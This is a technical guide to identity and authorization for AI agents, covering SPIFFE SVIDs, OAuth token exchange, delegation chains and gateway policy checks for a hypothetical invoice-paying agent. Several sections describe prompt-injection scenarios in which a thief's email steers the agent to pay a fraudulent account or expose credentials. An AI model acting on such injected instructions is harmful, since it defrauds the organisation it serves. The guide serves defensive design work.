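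Anthropic's *Use WIF with SPIFFE* describes a similar exchange for the Claude API. By default, Anthropic rejects SVIDs that last more than an hour. The customer sets the access token's lifetime separately. The sample uses 600 seconds, twice SPIRE's default for a JWT-SVID, so the token may outlast the SVID. A company that wants access to end when the SVID expires should test whether it does.

Both companies accept only JWT-SVIDs, so their customers must use the form that SPIFFE considers easier to misuse. The IETF Internet-Draft *OAuth SPIFFE Client Authentication* (2026) would let programs use either established form to log in to services that use OAuth, the common standard for granting limited access.

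### Guarding the socket

Anyone who gets the invoice agent's JWT-SVID can try to exchange it for access to OpenAI, so OpenAI tells customers to protect the Workload API socket. The socket has no password, so its security depends on who can reach it and how precisely the selectors identify the caller.

Suppose again that a developer gives the invoice agent a shell for unpacking attachments. Commands in that shell normally run under the same user number as the agent. With the sample entry, a command that called the socket would receive the invoice agent's SVID, which might then end up in the model's context or in an outgoing email. Example.org should run such tools under a different account, in a container without access to the socket.

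The SPIFFE specification guards against a related attack, in which an intruder makes a server send requests to addresses the intruder chooses, including local ones. The specification requires every request to the Workload API to carry a fixed marker, which such an intruder usually can't add. The marker is public, so it doesn't stop a program that can write its own requests.

Some software reads its token from a file, and that file needs protection too. Anthropic recommends keeping the file in memory that the agent shares with a small helper program, so the token is never written to disk.

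### Five agents that are hard to identify

Suppose example.org runs the invoice agent and the agent that answers suppliers' questions inside one process to save memory. The kernel reports the same process ID for both, so SPIRE gives them the same identities. The Workload API can return several SVIDs to one process, but either agent's code can use any of them. The gateway would have to let both agents make payments or neither.

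Some companies run one proxy per machine to handle connections for many programs, and the SPIFFE project acknowledges that its current standard would treat the proxy as the workload. The project is working on a new design, also incubating, in which a trusted broker can request an SVID for a particular program. The design doesn't separate two agents that share one process's memory, so those agents must run in separate processes with different selectors.

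A hundred copies of the invoice agent can share one SPIFFE ID, which gives them all the same rights. This is convenient, but if a payment goes wrong, the log shows only that "the invoice agent" made it, not which copy did. The WIT-SVID has an optional serial number that helps auditors trace a token, but copies on the same machine may receive the same serial number.

A developer removes a sentence about unusual invoices from the agent's prompt. If the prompt is in a separate file, the user ID, program file and container image stay the same, so the agent gets the same SVID as before. The image digest would change only if the prompt were part of the image. To detect the edit in other cases, example.org would need a selector that depends on the signed manifest.

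Prompt injection doesn't change the invoice agent's identity, so the agent keeps its valid SVID. Short SVID lifetimes don't help, because the attacker is steering the agent itself and SPIRE keeps renewing its credentials. If example.org notices the injection, it can delete the agent's registration entry. Under the specification, a program "should" stop using SVIDs that the Workload API no longer offers, but example.org can't count on a compromised program to comply. Example.org should therefore also block the agent at the gateway, which takes effect on the next call.

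Even so, the identity limits the harm. If the invoice agent follows instructions in an email to obtain the payroll agent's SVID, it will fail unless it can run something that matches the payroll agent's selectors.

On Ana's laptop, both parts of attestation are weaker. There is no cloud provider to confirm which machine it is, but SPIRE can use a key in a security chip if the laptop has one. SPIRE also offers a join token, which SPIFFE's *Configuring SPIRE* describes as simple and single-use. The token shows that whoever set up the SPIRE Agent had the secret at that moment, which is weaker evidence of the machine's identity than a key that can't leave the chip.

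If the agent runs under Ana's account, a selector for her user number also matches her email program and anything she downloads. A separate account or a container would give the agent properties of its own. But if Ana has administrator rights, she can run other programs under that account or alter the SPIRE Agent, so the identity isn't mandatory for her. Example.org could give laptop agents names such as `spiffe://example.org/laptops/invoice` and let those agents look up suppliers but not pay them.

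### Program, instance or task

Example.org has to decide whether a SPIFFE ID should name the invoice program, one running copy of it, or the task that copy is doing. SPIFFE permits all three, so the dispute is about how to use the standard.

*Agent Identity and Access Management*, a post from the software company Solo.io, argues for giving each copy of an agent its own identity. On Kubernetes, a system that runs containers on many machines, SPIFFE IDs usually come from service accounts, so all copies with the same account get the same ID. According to the post, this suits ordinary services but not agents, whose behaviour depends on their context and memory.

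The post gives a hypothetical example of four copies of a trading agent. One has learned from unusual market patterns and starts buying cryptocurrency at 3 a.m., within its permissions, while the others behave differently. Auditors will want to know which copy made the purchases, but they can't tell if all four share an ID. The post therefore proposes giving each copy its own ID, ending in `/instance/001`, `/instance/002` and so on.

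This is a good argument for recording the instance, provided that the platform assigns the number and the agent can't choose it. It is a weaker argument for giving each copy different rights. An instance ID doesn't explain why the copy bought cryptocurrency. Explaining that would take a record of its context and calls. If the copy restarted with the same memory, it would get a new ID and probably behave as before. The difference between copies also matters less for an invoice agent that starts each task with an empty context.

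Naming the program makes rules easier to write. One rule can cover all hundred copies, including those that start tomorrow. The post itself leaves open how to write rules for IDs that appear on the fly. A prefix such as `spiffe://example.org/agents/invoice/*` solves part of that problem, but not for spending limits. If the gateway allows each SPIFFE ID 5,000 euros a day, a hundred instance IDs can spend

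100 × 5,000 = 500,000 euros

Example.org would have to add up the payments for the whole group, which amounts to treating the program as the subject again.

The third option ties identity to the task. NIST says that many agents exist only briefly and that their credentials and permissions should be equally short-lived. A credential for Monday's invoices could expire once the agent had paid them, so an attacker who injected instructions on Tuesday couldn't use it.

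The difficulty is that the kernel can identify the calling process but not its task, such as whether Ana asked it to pay invoices or only to list them. SPIFFE also warns against putting facts into an SVID if they may change before the SVID expires. If the agent finished one task and began another, its SVID could still name the first. Task identities would work better if each task ran in its own container, though someone would still have to connect that container to Ana's request.

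Some designs leave the task out of the SPIFFE ID. IETF's *CB4A* (2026), another Internet-Draft, uses SPIFFE to identify the agent. A broker then gives the agent a separate, short-lived credential with narrow permissions, and the agent never receives the long-lived key. The WIT-SVID specification recommends that the proof accompanying the token cover a single action with specific parameters. A proof for paying 1,840 euros to A-7001 would be useless for a payment to B-9002, if the recipient compares the proof with the actual request. A prompt-injected agent could still produce a valid proof for B-9002, because it has the private key.

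For the invoice agent, the most practical arrangement is to write rules for the program, record the instance in the log, and put the task in a separate credential that also shows Ana's authority. A company whose agents keep long memories has more reason to give each one its own ID, because it may need to block one copy without stopping the others.

### Agent identities from Google Cloud and Microsoft

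A company that doesn't want to run SPIRE can get agent identities from its cloud provider. Google Cloud and Microsoft both introduced such services in 2025, initially as previews, and only Google built its service on SPIFFE.

Google Cloud gives each agent on its Agent Engine hosting service a SPIFFE ID and a certificate, which Google issues and renews. An administrator can grant rights to that ID as they would to any other Google Cloud account. The ID identifies the deployed agent, which is close to identifying the program, so copies that Google starts to handle more work share the same ID.

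Microsoft's Entra Agent ID gives each agent an account in Entra, Microsoft's directory of users and software. The agent's OAuth access tokens carry the account's Entra identifier and no SPIFFE ID. Entra does accept external JWT-SVIDs through a separate federation feature, much as OpenAI does.

An agent's account in Microsoft Entra has no password or key of its own. It gets its tokens through a "blueprint", a parent record that can serve many agents and holds the credentials for all of them. This lets a company manage many agents easily and disable them together. But anyone who steals a blueprint's credential can request tokens for every agent created from it. If that credential is a stored secret, anyone who copies it can use it, so the company should choose one of the options Entra supports that don't require a stored secret.

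## Delegation: acting with a user's authority

The invoice agent works for Ana, who may pay invoices of up to 2,000 euros each, and for her colleague Ben, who may read invoices but not pay them. It uses the same SVID for both, and example.org's policy lets it pay up to 5,000 euros at a time. If the gateway checks only the agent's permissions, Ben can get a payment of 4,500 euros just by asking. The agent is then a confused deputy, even without a prompt injection, because it uses its own authority to do something Ben isn't allowed to do.

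The gateway therefore has to identify the user the agent is working for. Since the model writes the tool call's arguments, the user's identity has to come from a signed token issued by a server where Ana has logged in.

### Impersonation and delegation

*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues) distinguishes impersonation from delegation. If an agent impersonates a user, Ana, its token names only her, and a server that receives the token can't tell the agent from her. The token can still be limited in scope or short-lived, so impersonation is better than giving the agent her password. Under delegation, the agent keeps its own identity and the token names both of them.

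| | Impersonation | Delegation |
|---|---|---|
| Names in the token | Ana | Ana and the invoice agent |
| Entry in the payment log | Ana paid INV-2041 | The invoice agent paid INV-2041 for Ana |
| Limits a server can apply from the token | Ana's | Ana's and the agent's |
| Way to stop the agent | Block Ana's tokens, including those she uses herself | Block the agent while Ana keeps working |

The third row matters if Ana is promoted and her own limit rises to 20,000 euros. An agent that impersonates her could then pay 20,000 euros too, because the token contains nothing that would make the server apply the agent's limit.

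The OpenID Foundation's *Response to NIST Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations* (2026) describes a cruder form of impersonation, in which people share their own passwords and session cookies with agents. Members of the group that wrote it report that AI assistants at private equity firms read deal documents under partners' accounts, and AI agents at insurers decide claims while logged in as human adjusters. The members give no figures, so their reports show that the practice has reached sensitive work but not how common it is.

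### Exchanging two tokens for one

Token exchange is a way to get a token that names both Ana and the agent. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes internet standards, standardised it as RFC 8693. A program sends the tokens it has to an authorization server, which issues a company's access tokens, and receives a new one. At example.org it could work like this:

1. Ana logs in, and the agent's software receives a token about her. A field called `may_act` names the invoice agent as a program that may act for her.
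2. The agent's software requests a JWT-SVID with the authorization server as its audience.
3. It sends both to the authorization server, with Ana's token as the `subject_token` and the SVID as the `actor_token`. It also states where it wants to use the new token and for what.
4. The server validates both tokens, checks that the SVID belongs to the program named in `may_act`, and applies its own policy.
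5. The server returns a new token, valid in this example for five minutes.
6. The agent's software attaches the new token to the `pay_invoice` call. The gateway checks its signature, audience and expiry time, and the decision point compares the call with Ana's rights and the agent's.

The new token might contain:

```json
{
  "iss": "https://login.example.org",
  "aud": "https://gateway.example.org",
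  "exp": 1791201900,
  "scope": "invoices:pay",
  "sub": "ana@example.org",
  "act": { "sub": "spiffe://example.org/agents/invoice" }
}
```

The subject, `sub`, is Ana, whose authority the agent is using. The actor, `act`, is the invoice agent. The audience, `aud`, is the gateway, so any other server should reject the token. The scope covers paying invoices but not, for instance, changing supplier records.

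Ana's 2,000-euro limit is not in this token. The decision point can look it up under her name, or the authorization server can add it in `authorization_details`, a structured field from a related OAuth standard. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026), guidance from an industry group, recommends that field for describing concrete operations. Putting the limit in the token saves a lookup, but if Ana's manager lowers it, the old limit still applies until the token expires.

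Whether the new token names both Ana and the agent depends on how example.org configures the exchange. If the agent's software leaves out the actor token, it gets an impersonation token that names only Ana. Even with an actor token, the authorization server's policy determines whether the new token names both. The gateway should therefore refuse any payment whose token has no `act` field.

A request can also be too broad. If it lists several scopes and several target servers, it covers every scope at every server. A request for "read" and "pay" at both the mail server and the payment server covers four combinations, although the agent needs only two.

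The new token can also outlast the old one. In the standard's example of delegation, the user's token has 50 seconds left when it is exchanged, and the new token is valid for an hour. Jones and colleagues allow this because the exchange creates no lasting link between the two tokens. Example.org can configure its server to be stricter, much as OpenAI does when it limits an access token to the lifetime of the SVID behind it.

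The agent's software should hold the token and keep it out of the model's context. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) forbids giving the language model access to any of the agent's credentials, because a prompt injection could lead the model to disclose them.

### Permission intersection

Once a token names both Ana and the agent, a rule can require both of them to have the right in question. Red Hat's *Wiring zero trust identity for AI agents* (2026) calls this permission intersection. If *R*(*u*) is the set of calls the user may make and *R*(*a*) the set the agent may make, the agent may make a call *c* for that user only if

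*c* ∈ *R*(*u*) ∩ *R*(*a*)

For a payment limit, this means that the lower figure applies:

| Person asking | Own limit | Agent's limit | Largest payment through the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2,000 euros | 5,000 euros | 2,000 euros |
| Ben | 0 euros | 5,000 euros | 0 euros |
| The finance director | 50,000 euros | 5,000 euros | 5,000 euros |

Red Hat's demonstration applies the rule to documents. A user named Alice belongs to the engineering and finance departments. An agent called `reviewer-ops` has access to engineering and administration, so it can read only engineering documents on her behalf.

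The demonstration uses SPIFFE to secure connections between services. When Alice's request arrives, a proxy beside the agent service exchanges her login token for one that names both her and the agent. A policy engine then looks up the rights of both. Because the proxy handles the exchange, the agent's code contains no login logic that a developer could get wrong.

Kagenti, an open-source project for managing agents, finds newly deployed agents through their A2A Agent Cards and registers them. Registration gives an agent no rights. For example, a new agent called `summarizer-everything` can't read anything until an administrator writes a policy for it.

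According to Red Hat, a thief who steals such a token still can't get past the SPIFFE check on the connection. That protects against an outsider, but in the main demonstration one agent service handles requests for all the agents. Its certificate identifies the service, and only the token shows which agent is acting. An intruder who controlled that service would have its certificate and every token that passed through it. Red Hat notes that Kagenti can give agents their own SPIFFE identities where the deployment supports it. Example.org should use a separate identity for any agent that makes payments.

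Red Hat presents the design as a work in progress, not a supported product. It also acknowledges that outside services such as GitHub and Slack don't accept these tokens, so another component has to translate them into each service's credentials. Example.org would have the same problem with its bank.

### Rights of the agent's own

Some agents also work without a user. The Coalition for Secure AI separates an agent's own rights from those it uses on someone's behalf. Its invoice agent, which resembles example.org's, may make small payments automatically within strict limits.

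This creates a way around the intersection. Suppose the payment server accepts calls from the agent alone, for a nightly run. If Ben asks for a payment and the agent sends the call without a user's token, the server treats it as part of the nightly run and pays. Example.org can prevent this by giving the invoice agent no payment rights of its own. If the nightly run is needed, a separate program with a different SPIFFE ID can do it, and Ben should not be able to send requests to that program.

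An agent still needs some rights of its own, however. Hardy's compiler had a good reason to write usage statistics to a file that its users could not change. Similarly, the invoice agent may need to write to a log that Ana can't edit. Intersection suits actions that a user requests, but the agent needs separate, narrow rights for routine duties like logging.

An agent in a group chat has several users at once. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, OpenID Foundation, October 2025) gives the example of a finance chief who has an agent answer questions in a shared channel. The agent can read salary data on the chief's authority and may reveal it to everyone there. To prevent this, the agent would have to use only the rights that all members share, but OAuth was designed for one user at a time and has no standard way to express that limit.

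### When the invoice agent asks another agent to pay

Suppose example.org moves `pay_invoice` to a separate payment agent, which serves several departments and may pay up to 20,000 euros. Ana asks the invoice agent to pay an invoice for 4,500 euros, and it sends the payment agent an ordinary message asking for the transfer. The payment agent makes the transfer using its own rights. This effectively raises Ana's limit from 2,000 to 20,000 euros, and the payment server's log lists only the payment agent.

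The invoice agent could forward Ana's token with the message. The log would then list the invoice agent as the actor, although the payment agent made the call. The payment agent could also use the token for anything else within the token's scope. Kasselman and colleagues advise against letting tools forward tokens this way because doing so makes theft and misuse more likely.

A second exchange is better. The payment agent sends the authorization server the token it received, along with its own SVID, and gets a token with these names:

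```json
{
  "sub": "ana@example.org",
  "act": {
    "sub": "spiffe://example.org/agents/payments",
    "act": { "sub": "spiffe://example.org/agents/invoice" }
  }
}
```

The outer `act` names the current actor, and the inner one names the agent before it. An auditor can follow the payment back to Ana, and the decision point can apply her limit of 2,000 euros.

Authority can still grow along this chain. Under RFC 8693, a server that receives the token must base its access decision only on the top-level fields and the current actor, and earlier actors are listed only for information. Suppose the finance director, whose limit is 50,000 euros, asks the invoice agent for a payment of 12,000 euros. The invoice agent may pay only 5,000, so it passes the request to the payment agent. The decision point checks the payment against the director's limit and the payment agent's limit of 20,000, and allows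 the call.

To prevent this, the authorization server has to put the invoice agent's limit into the new token's top-level fields during the exchange. With *L*_user as the user's limit and *L*₁ to *L*ₙ as the limits of the agents in the chain, the largest permitted payment should be

min(*L*_user, *L*₁, …, *L*ₙ)

For the director this gives min(50,000, 5,000, 20,000) = 5,000 euros, so the decision point refuses the call. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends that permissions narrow at each step and never exceed those of whoever delegates, and that delegation chains have a maximum length.

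Narrowing permissions limits what each agent may do, but not what data agents pass to each other. A competitor's bank details could still leak through a chain of agents that all hold valid tokens, so example.org also needs to label the data.

### Narrowing a token without the server

Each exchange requires a call to the authorization server, which adds a delay but lets the company enforce its policy at every step. South describes an alternative in which the holder narrows a token itself. One such format is the macaroon, which uses a keyed hash function called HMAC. The issuer has a secret key *K* and computes

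*s*₀ = HMAC(*K*, *identifier*)

To add a restriction *c*₁, such as "at most 1,840 euros", the invoice agent's software computes

*s*₁ = HMAC(*s*₀, *c*₁)

It passes on the restriction and *s*₁ but not *s*₀. The payment agent can add further restrictions in the same way. It can't remove the first one, because that would require *s*₀, which it can't compute from *s*₁. The issuer checks the token by recomputing the whole chain with *K*.

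The drawback is revocation. If Ana withdraws her permission, the authorization server may not know which narrower tokens exist, and South calls this problem largely unsolved. Server-based exchange has a milder version of it. If every exchange gives a full lifetime *L*, and each agent waits until its token has almost expired, a chain of *n* tokens can last for nearly

*n* × *L*

Three five-minute tokens could thus extend Ana's authority to almost 15 minutes. Example.org can avoid this by never letting a new token expire later than the one it came from. South also suggests limiting how many operations a token permits. A token that allows only one payment can do little harm even if revocation is slow, as long as the payment server counts its uses.

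### Transaction Tokens

An access token for paying invoices usually works for many payments, so passing it around is risky. Suppose the payment server is split into several services, including one that checks accounts and another that sends transfers to the bank. If they pass the token along and one of them leaks it, a thief could start a different payment.

Kasselman and colleagues recommend exchanging the access token for a Transaction Token, which covers a single transaction:

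1. The payment server receives the call for 1,840 euros to A-7001 with an access token.
2. It exchanges the access token for a Transaction Token with the caller's identity, the details of the payment and a unique transaction number.
3. The internal services pass on only the Transaction Token and compare their work with its details.
4. If a service needs to call another agent or an outside tool, it can exchange the Transaction Token for a suitable access token.

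Someone who steals the Transaction Token can't use it as an access token or change the amount. But this protection starts only when the server issues the token, so if the agent has already asked for a payment to B-9002, the token will carry B-9002 unchanged through every service.

### The standards in October 2026

Token exchange itself is stable, but the rules for applying it to agents are still changing. The documents don't even agree on which field names the user and which names the agent:

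| Document | Version and status | User | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jones and colleagues | RFC 8693, a Proposed Standard | `sub` | `act` |
| Kasselman and colleagues | Version 03, 6 July 2026; since replaced by a working-group draft | `sub` | `client_id` |
| South | October 2025; a discussion paper | `sub` | `act` or `azp` |
| Coalition for Secure AI | Version 1.0, 20 March 2026; industry guidance | `sub` | `act` |
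| Red Hat | June 2026; a demonstration | `act` | `sub` |

Red Hat's sample token reverses the usual order by putting the agent in `sub`. A gateway that expected the user there would look for a personal payment limit under the agent's name. If it found none, refusing the call would only be a nuisance, but applying a generous default limit might let Ben pay.

The draft by Kasselman and colleagues is the closest thing to a common plan for using SPIFFE and OAuth together. It treats an agent as a workload and defines no new protocol. The user approves the agent's access in a browser, and the authorization server returns a one-time code. The agent's software exchanges the code for an access token, proving its identity with an SVID or a similar credential instead of a stored password.

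The first version appeared in March 2026. WIMSE, the IETF's working group on workload identity, has since adopted the draft. The record for Kasselman and colleagues' draft, updated on 9 September, lists `draft-ietf-wimse-aims` as its replacement. Adoption means the group has agreed to work on the text, which can still change a great deal before it becomes an RFC. A company that builds on version 03 should compare it with the new draft.

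Two proposals address gaps in RFC 8693, and neither had a working group's backing in the versions cited here. In *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) point out that the standard allows nested actors but has no common rules for preserving and validating the chain of actors. Version 01, from 15 June, is valid until 17 December. In *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, McGuinness (2026) proposes a consistent way to name actors in different kinds of token, including Transaction Tokens. Version 00, from April, expires on 1 November.

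South considers today's standards adequate for one agent that uses several tools within a single company. They are much weaker between companies, because SPIFFE relies on evidence from infrastructure that the other company can't inspect. Example.org's invoice agent and payment agent both work within one company, so it doesn't have to wait for the drafts. It needs to settle on one token layout and test it at every server.

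### A valid token for an unwanted payment

None of this stops the payment to B-9002. The amount of 1,840 euros is below both Ana's limit and the agent's, Ana really has logged in, and every signature is valid. She delegated the right to pay invoices, and the token can't show that this payment would go to a thief she never wanted to pay.

A more detailed token doesn't necessarily help. The authorization server could limit the token to a single invoice, amount and account, but if the agent requests it after reading the mail, the account number may come from the thief. Kasselman and colleagues expect the agent's task to be translated into permissions beforehand and leave that step outside their draft. The Coalition for Secure AI suggests adding an intent claim, such as "process_invoice", but the fraudulent payment would fit that description too.

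South describes Google's Agent Payments Protocol, which records what the user wanted in signed documents called mandates. An Intent Mandate contains the user's general instruction, and a Cart Mandate contains approval of one specific purchase. For tasks the user has authorised in advance, the agent can create the Cart Mandate itself if the purchase exactly meets the Intent Mandate's conditions.

If Ana's Intent Mandate covered only "last week's invoices", the thief's invoice might qualify. If the mandate also required an account on file, that condition would rule out B-9002, and the signature would only prove that Ana had agreed to the condition. Signing each payment separately would bring back the problem of reflexive approval.

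The authorization server can also ask Ana to confirm on her phone. Kasselman and colleagues require this confirmation to go through the server, because a click in the agent's window is not sufficient authorization. The protocol they suggest lets the agent supply a message explaining the request, but as with any approval, that text should come from the gateway.

Delegation limits what the thief's email can achieve. If the agent reads the email while working for Ben, it cannot make any payment, and if it is working for Ana, no single payment can exceed 2,000 euros. The rule about accounts on file is still needed to block payments to the thief up to that limit, and it applies no matter whose authority the agent is using.

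## From signed manifest to refused call: how the three parts fit together

The thief's invoice for 1,840 euros can pass separate checks of Ana's token, the agent's identity and the amount, because each check covers a different fact about the call. The gateway has to combine these checks and confirm that the manifest, the identity and the rules all apply to the same agent. A valid signature and a valid SVID don't prove this on their own.

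### From approval to the first payment

Suppose example.org runs its agents in containers on Kubernetes. The invoice agent gets from approval to its first payment in eight steps:

1. Developers prepare version 7 of the manifest, and the security team signs it. The build system packs the manifest, the prompt and the agent's code into a container image and signs the image.
2. The deployment system verifies both signatures before the agent starts. With Kyverno, a policy tool for Kubernetes, the cluster refuses an image that has no signature, and also one that somebody signed with a different key.
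3. The container starts, and the SPIRE Agent on that machine compares its properties with the registration entry.
4. SPIRE issues an SVID for `spiffe://example.org/agents/invoice`.
5. Ana logs in, and the agent's software exchanges her token and its own SVID for a token that names them both.
6. The model proposes a payment, and the agent's software sends the call to the gateway with that token.
7. The gateway verifies the credentials, looks up the manifest and the rules for the SPIFFE ID, and holds the call until the decision point answers.
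8. The gateway forwards or refuses the call and writes a log entry.

The last three steps happen for every call, but the deployment system verifies the signatures only when the agent starts. If the agent starts at 9 a.m. and makes a payment at 4 p.m., the payment relies on a signature check that is seven hours old.

The log entry should include the manifest's hash and the policy's version, along with the names, the arguments and the answer. Both files change, so an auditor who reads the log in December can't judge a decision from October without knowing which versions applied.

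### One condition for every call

Let *c* be the call, *a* the agent that sends it, *m* the manifest on record for that agent and *t* the current time. The gateway forwards the call only if

*Valid*(*m*, *t*) ∧ *Attested*(*a*, *t*) ∧ *Bound*(*a*, *m*) ∧ *c* ∈ *M* ∩ *P* ∩ *D* ∧ *Flow*(*c*)

where ∧ means "and". The terms have these meanings:

- *Valid*: the manifest has a genuine signature, hasn't expired and isn't older than the last version the gateway accepted.
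- *Attested*: the sender has proved its SPIFFE ID with a current SVID.
- *Bound*: the agent with that SPIFFE ID runs the configuration in that manifest.
- *M*, *P* and *D*: the sets of calls that the manifest, the policy and Ana's delegation allow.
- *Flow*: the data in the call comes from sources that example.org trusts for that purpose. For `pay_invoice`, the account must be in the supplier register.

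The manifest sets a ceiling of 10,000 euros per payment, the policy 5,000 and Ana's delegation 2,000. With a valid manifest and a genuine agent, five payments would turn out like this:

| Payment | Manifest | Policy | Delegation | Flow rule | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12,000 euros to A-7001 | No | No | No | Yes | Deny |
| 7,000 euros to A-7001 | Yes | No | No | Yes | Deny |
| 3,000 euros to A-7001 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Deny |
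| 1,800 euros to A-7001 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Allow |
| 1,800 euros to B-9002 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Deny |

The payment of 3,000 euros fails only because of Ana's limit. Two payments of 1,500 euros would both pass, so example.org's payment server still needs to keep the running total.

The manifest's 10,000-euro ceiling has no effect while the policy's limit is lower, but it can reduce the damage from a mistake. If an administrator types 50,000 into the policy instead of 5,000, the finance director, whose own limit is 50,000 euros, still can't pay more than 10,000 euros at a time through the agent.

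A gateway should evaluate every condition, even after one has failed and the call is certain to be denied. If the thief's invoice is for 3,000 euros, a gateway that stops at Ana's limit logs a routine refusal, and nobody learns about account B-9002. Different failures also concern different people. A payment over the limit concerns Ana's manager, and an unknown account concerns the clerk who maintains the register. An invalid manifest should go to the security team at once, because someone may have tampered with the agent.

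### Binding the manifest to the identity

*Bound* is the hardest condition to check because an SVID contains a name, a manifest contains hashes, and neither has to refer to the other.

Example.org can put the manifest inside the container image and use the image's digest as a selector. Changing one digit of the ceiling then gives a different digest, and SPIRE won't issue the SVID until an administrator registers the new one. This is a tight connection, but it means that even a corrected typo needs a new image and a new registration entry. During an upgrade, versions 6 and 7 may also run side by side under one SPIFFE ID, and the gateway then can't tell which manifest applies. Putting the version in the name, as in `spiffe://example.org/agents/invoice/v7`, solves that. (The manifest can't record the digest of its own image, because writing the digest into the file would change it.)

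Another way is to have the deployment system verify the manifest's signature and then label the running container, for example with `manifest: approved`, which SPIRE uses as a selector. A new version then needs no new registration entry. But anyone who can edit the agent's deployment can write a Kubernetes label. If that includes developers, they can label an unsigned configuration as approved, which makes the control discretionary for them. The cluster must therefore allow only the deployment system to set this label. The deployment system must also compare version numbers, since version 6 has a valid signature too.

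Example.org can also leave SPIRE alone and keep a table in the gateway:

```
spiffe://example.org/agents/invoice  ->  version 7, sha256:9e1b...
```

When a call arrives, the gateway looks up the sender's SPIFFE ID in a table, loads the manifest whose hash is listed there, and applies that manifest's tool list and ceiling. An administrator can withdraw the manifest by deleting one line from the table. However, the table only records what the agent should be running. If a developer deploys the agent with a different prompt that no selector covers, the gateway still applies the limits from version 7 of the manifest, even though that version no longer describes the agent.

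The digest and the table work well together because the digest is evidence of what started, and the gateway uses the table to determine which ceiling to apply. The extra registration work seems worth it for an agent that can make payments. A company that releases new versions of a harmless agent several times a day might prefer the label.

### SPIRE's support for Sigstore

SPIRE can verify image signatures itself, so it doesn't need a label set by somebody else. According to pkg.go.dev's *sigstore* (2024), the reference page for this part of SPIRE 1.11.0, SPIRE takes the digest of the caller's image and verifies the image's signatures, its entry in Sigstore's public log and any signed statements about how it was built. SPIRE also checks that the signer is on the administrator's configured list, then returns details of the signature as selectors. A registration entry can use these to require,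 for example, that example.org's build system signed the image.

This verifies a signature on the image, so it covers the manifest only if the manifest is inside the image. A selector for the signer also matches every image that signer has ever signed, whereas a digest matches only one. Version 6, with its ceiling of 50,000 euros, would therefore still get an SVID. The gateway's table would keep payments to version 7's ceiling, but the agent would be running the old prompt.

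An administrator can weaken the check by configuring SPIRE to ignore the public log or the statements about the build, or to skip listed images altogether. SPIRE returns no signature selectors for a skipped image, so a registration entry that requires one won't match, which is the safe outcome. But an entry that requires only user number 1042 will match without any signature check. According to pkg.go.dev, the latest version of the software no longer contains this package. The function may have moved, but example.org should test the release it installs and not rely on a description from 2024.

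A setting in SPIRE's Kubernetes plugin can also undermine a selector. Kubernetes runs containers in groups called pods, and an older version of the plugin, documented on pkg.go.dev, lets an administrator turn off the selectors for individual containers. SPIRE can then identify a program by its pod alone, which helps when a container isn't ready yet. But if the invoice agent shares its pod with a debugging program, that program may match the same entry and receive the agent's SVID, so Example.org should leave the container selectors on.

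Other SPIFFE issuers offer similar checks. Teleport's *Sigstore Workload Attestation* describes a program that identifies the caller's image, fetches the signatures for that image's digest from the registry, and sends them with the SVID request. A central service then checks them against the customer's policy. SPIRL's *Kubernetes Workload Attestor* can also make an SVID depend on a verified signature, but only if the customer turns verification on.

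### When the configuration changes after the check

Suppose the invoice agent starts at nine with the approved prompt. To save developers a restart, its software reads the prompt again every hour from a shared settings store. At half past nine, someone removes the sentence about unusual invoices from the stored copy, and at ten the agent starts using the new text. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem, and it defeats all three ways of binding the manifest to the identity:

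| Binding | After the reload |
|---|---|
| Image digest as a selector | The new prompt came from outside the image, so the digest still matches and SPIRE keeps renewing the SVID |
| Label set after verification | The label stays on the container, because nothing verifies the configuration again |
| Table in the gateway | The table still lists version 7, and the agent's calls don't reveal which prompt produced them |

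Checking at deployment has the same limitation even without a reload. Kyverno verifies an image when Kubernetes creates or updates a pod, but never rechecks a running pod, according to *03 image signing and provenance*, a guide to signing software for Kubernetes. The guide suggests only logging violations at first, then refusing unsigned images in one part of the cluster at a time. Moving from logging to refusing affects only new pods, so an unsigned agent from the week before keeps running until someone restarts it.

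Some limits still hold after the reload because the gateway applies its own copy of the manifest. The new prompt can't raise the ceiling or add a tool, but it can change what the agent does within those limits, for instance by making it pay doubtful invoices it would previously have reported to Ana.

The simplest remedy is to forbid reloading. The agent's software reads the prompt only from the image, the container can't write to its own files, and every change requires a restart, which means a new signature check and a new attestation. Each restart briefly interrupts the agent, which is acceptable for an invoice agent.

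A company that can't tolerate restarts could put a proxy between the agent and the model. The proxy hashes the operator's instructions in every request and blocks the request if the hash differs from the one in the manifest. This checks the text sent to the model, wherever the agent's software got it. It works only if the instructions are a fixed block, separate from Ana's requests and the emails.

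### Taking one part away

It is reasonable to ask whether a company needs all of this. Suppose example.org drops one condition and keeps the rest:

| Without | What becomes possible |
|---|---|
| The signed manifest | A publisher can change a tool's description, or a developer the prompt, without anyone's approval. A typing error in the policy can raise the agent's limit to 50,000 euros |
| Attested identity | A program with a copy of the agent's key can pose as the agent. If it also obtains a token from Ana, it can pay up to 2,000 euros at a time |
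| The binding | An agent with a different prompt gets the approved agent's identity |
| The policy | The finance director can pay 10,000 euros at a time through the agent instead of 5,000 |
| Delegation | Ben can have the agent pay an invoice for 4,500 euros |
| The flow rule | The agent pays 1,800 euros to B-9002, or mails one supplier's bank details to another |

The thief's email succeeds without further help only in the last row, so dropping the flow rule would harm example.org the most. The manifest protects against changes to the agent itself and doesn't affect the outcome of any of the five payments in the earlier table. A company with one agent and four tools that it wrote itself could reasonably add the manifest last, but a company that installs tools from outside publishers needs it much sooner.

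The gateway isn't in the table because without it nothing evaluates the condition.

### How long a withdrawn agent can still act

Suppose example.org discovers at noon that the invoice agent is paying doubtful invoices, and decides to withdraw it. The agent's tokens last 300 seconds, and the gateway keeps a copy of the policy for 60 seconds before it fetches a new one. How long the agent can go on depends on what the administrator does and on which component consults the policy:

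| Administrator's action | What the gateway checks at each call | Longest remaining time |
|---|---|---|
| Deletes the registration entry | The token | 300 seconds |
| Blocks the SPIFFE ID in the policy | The token and the policy | 60 seconds |
| Does both | The token and the policy | 60 seconds |
| Blocks the SPIFFE ID in the policy | Only the token, because the authorization server consults the policy | 360 seconds |

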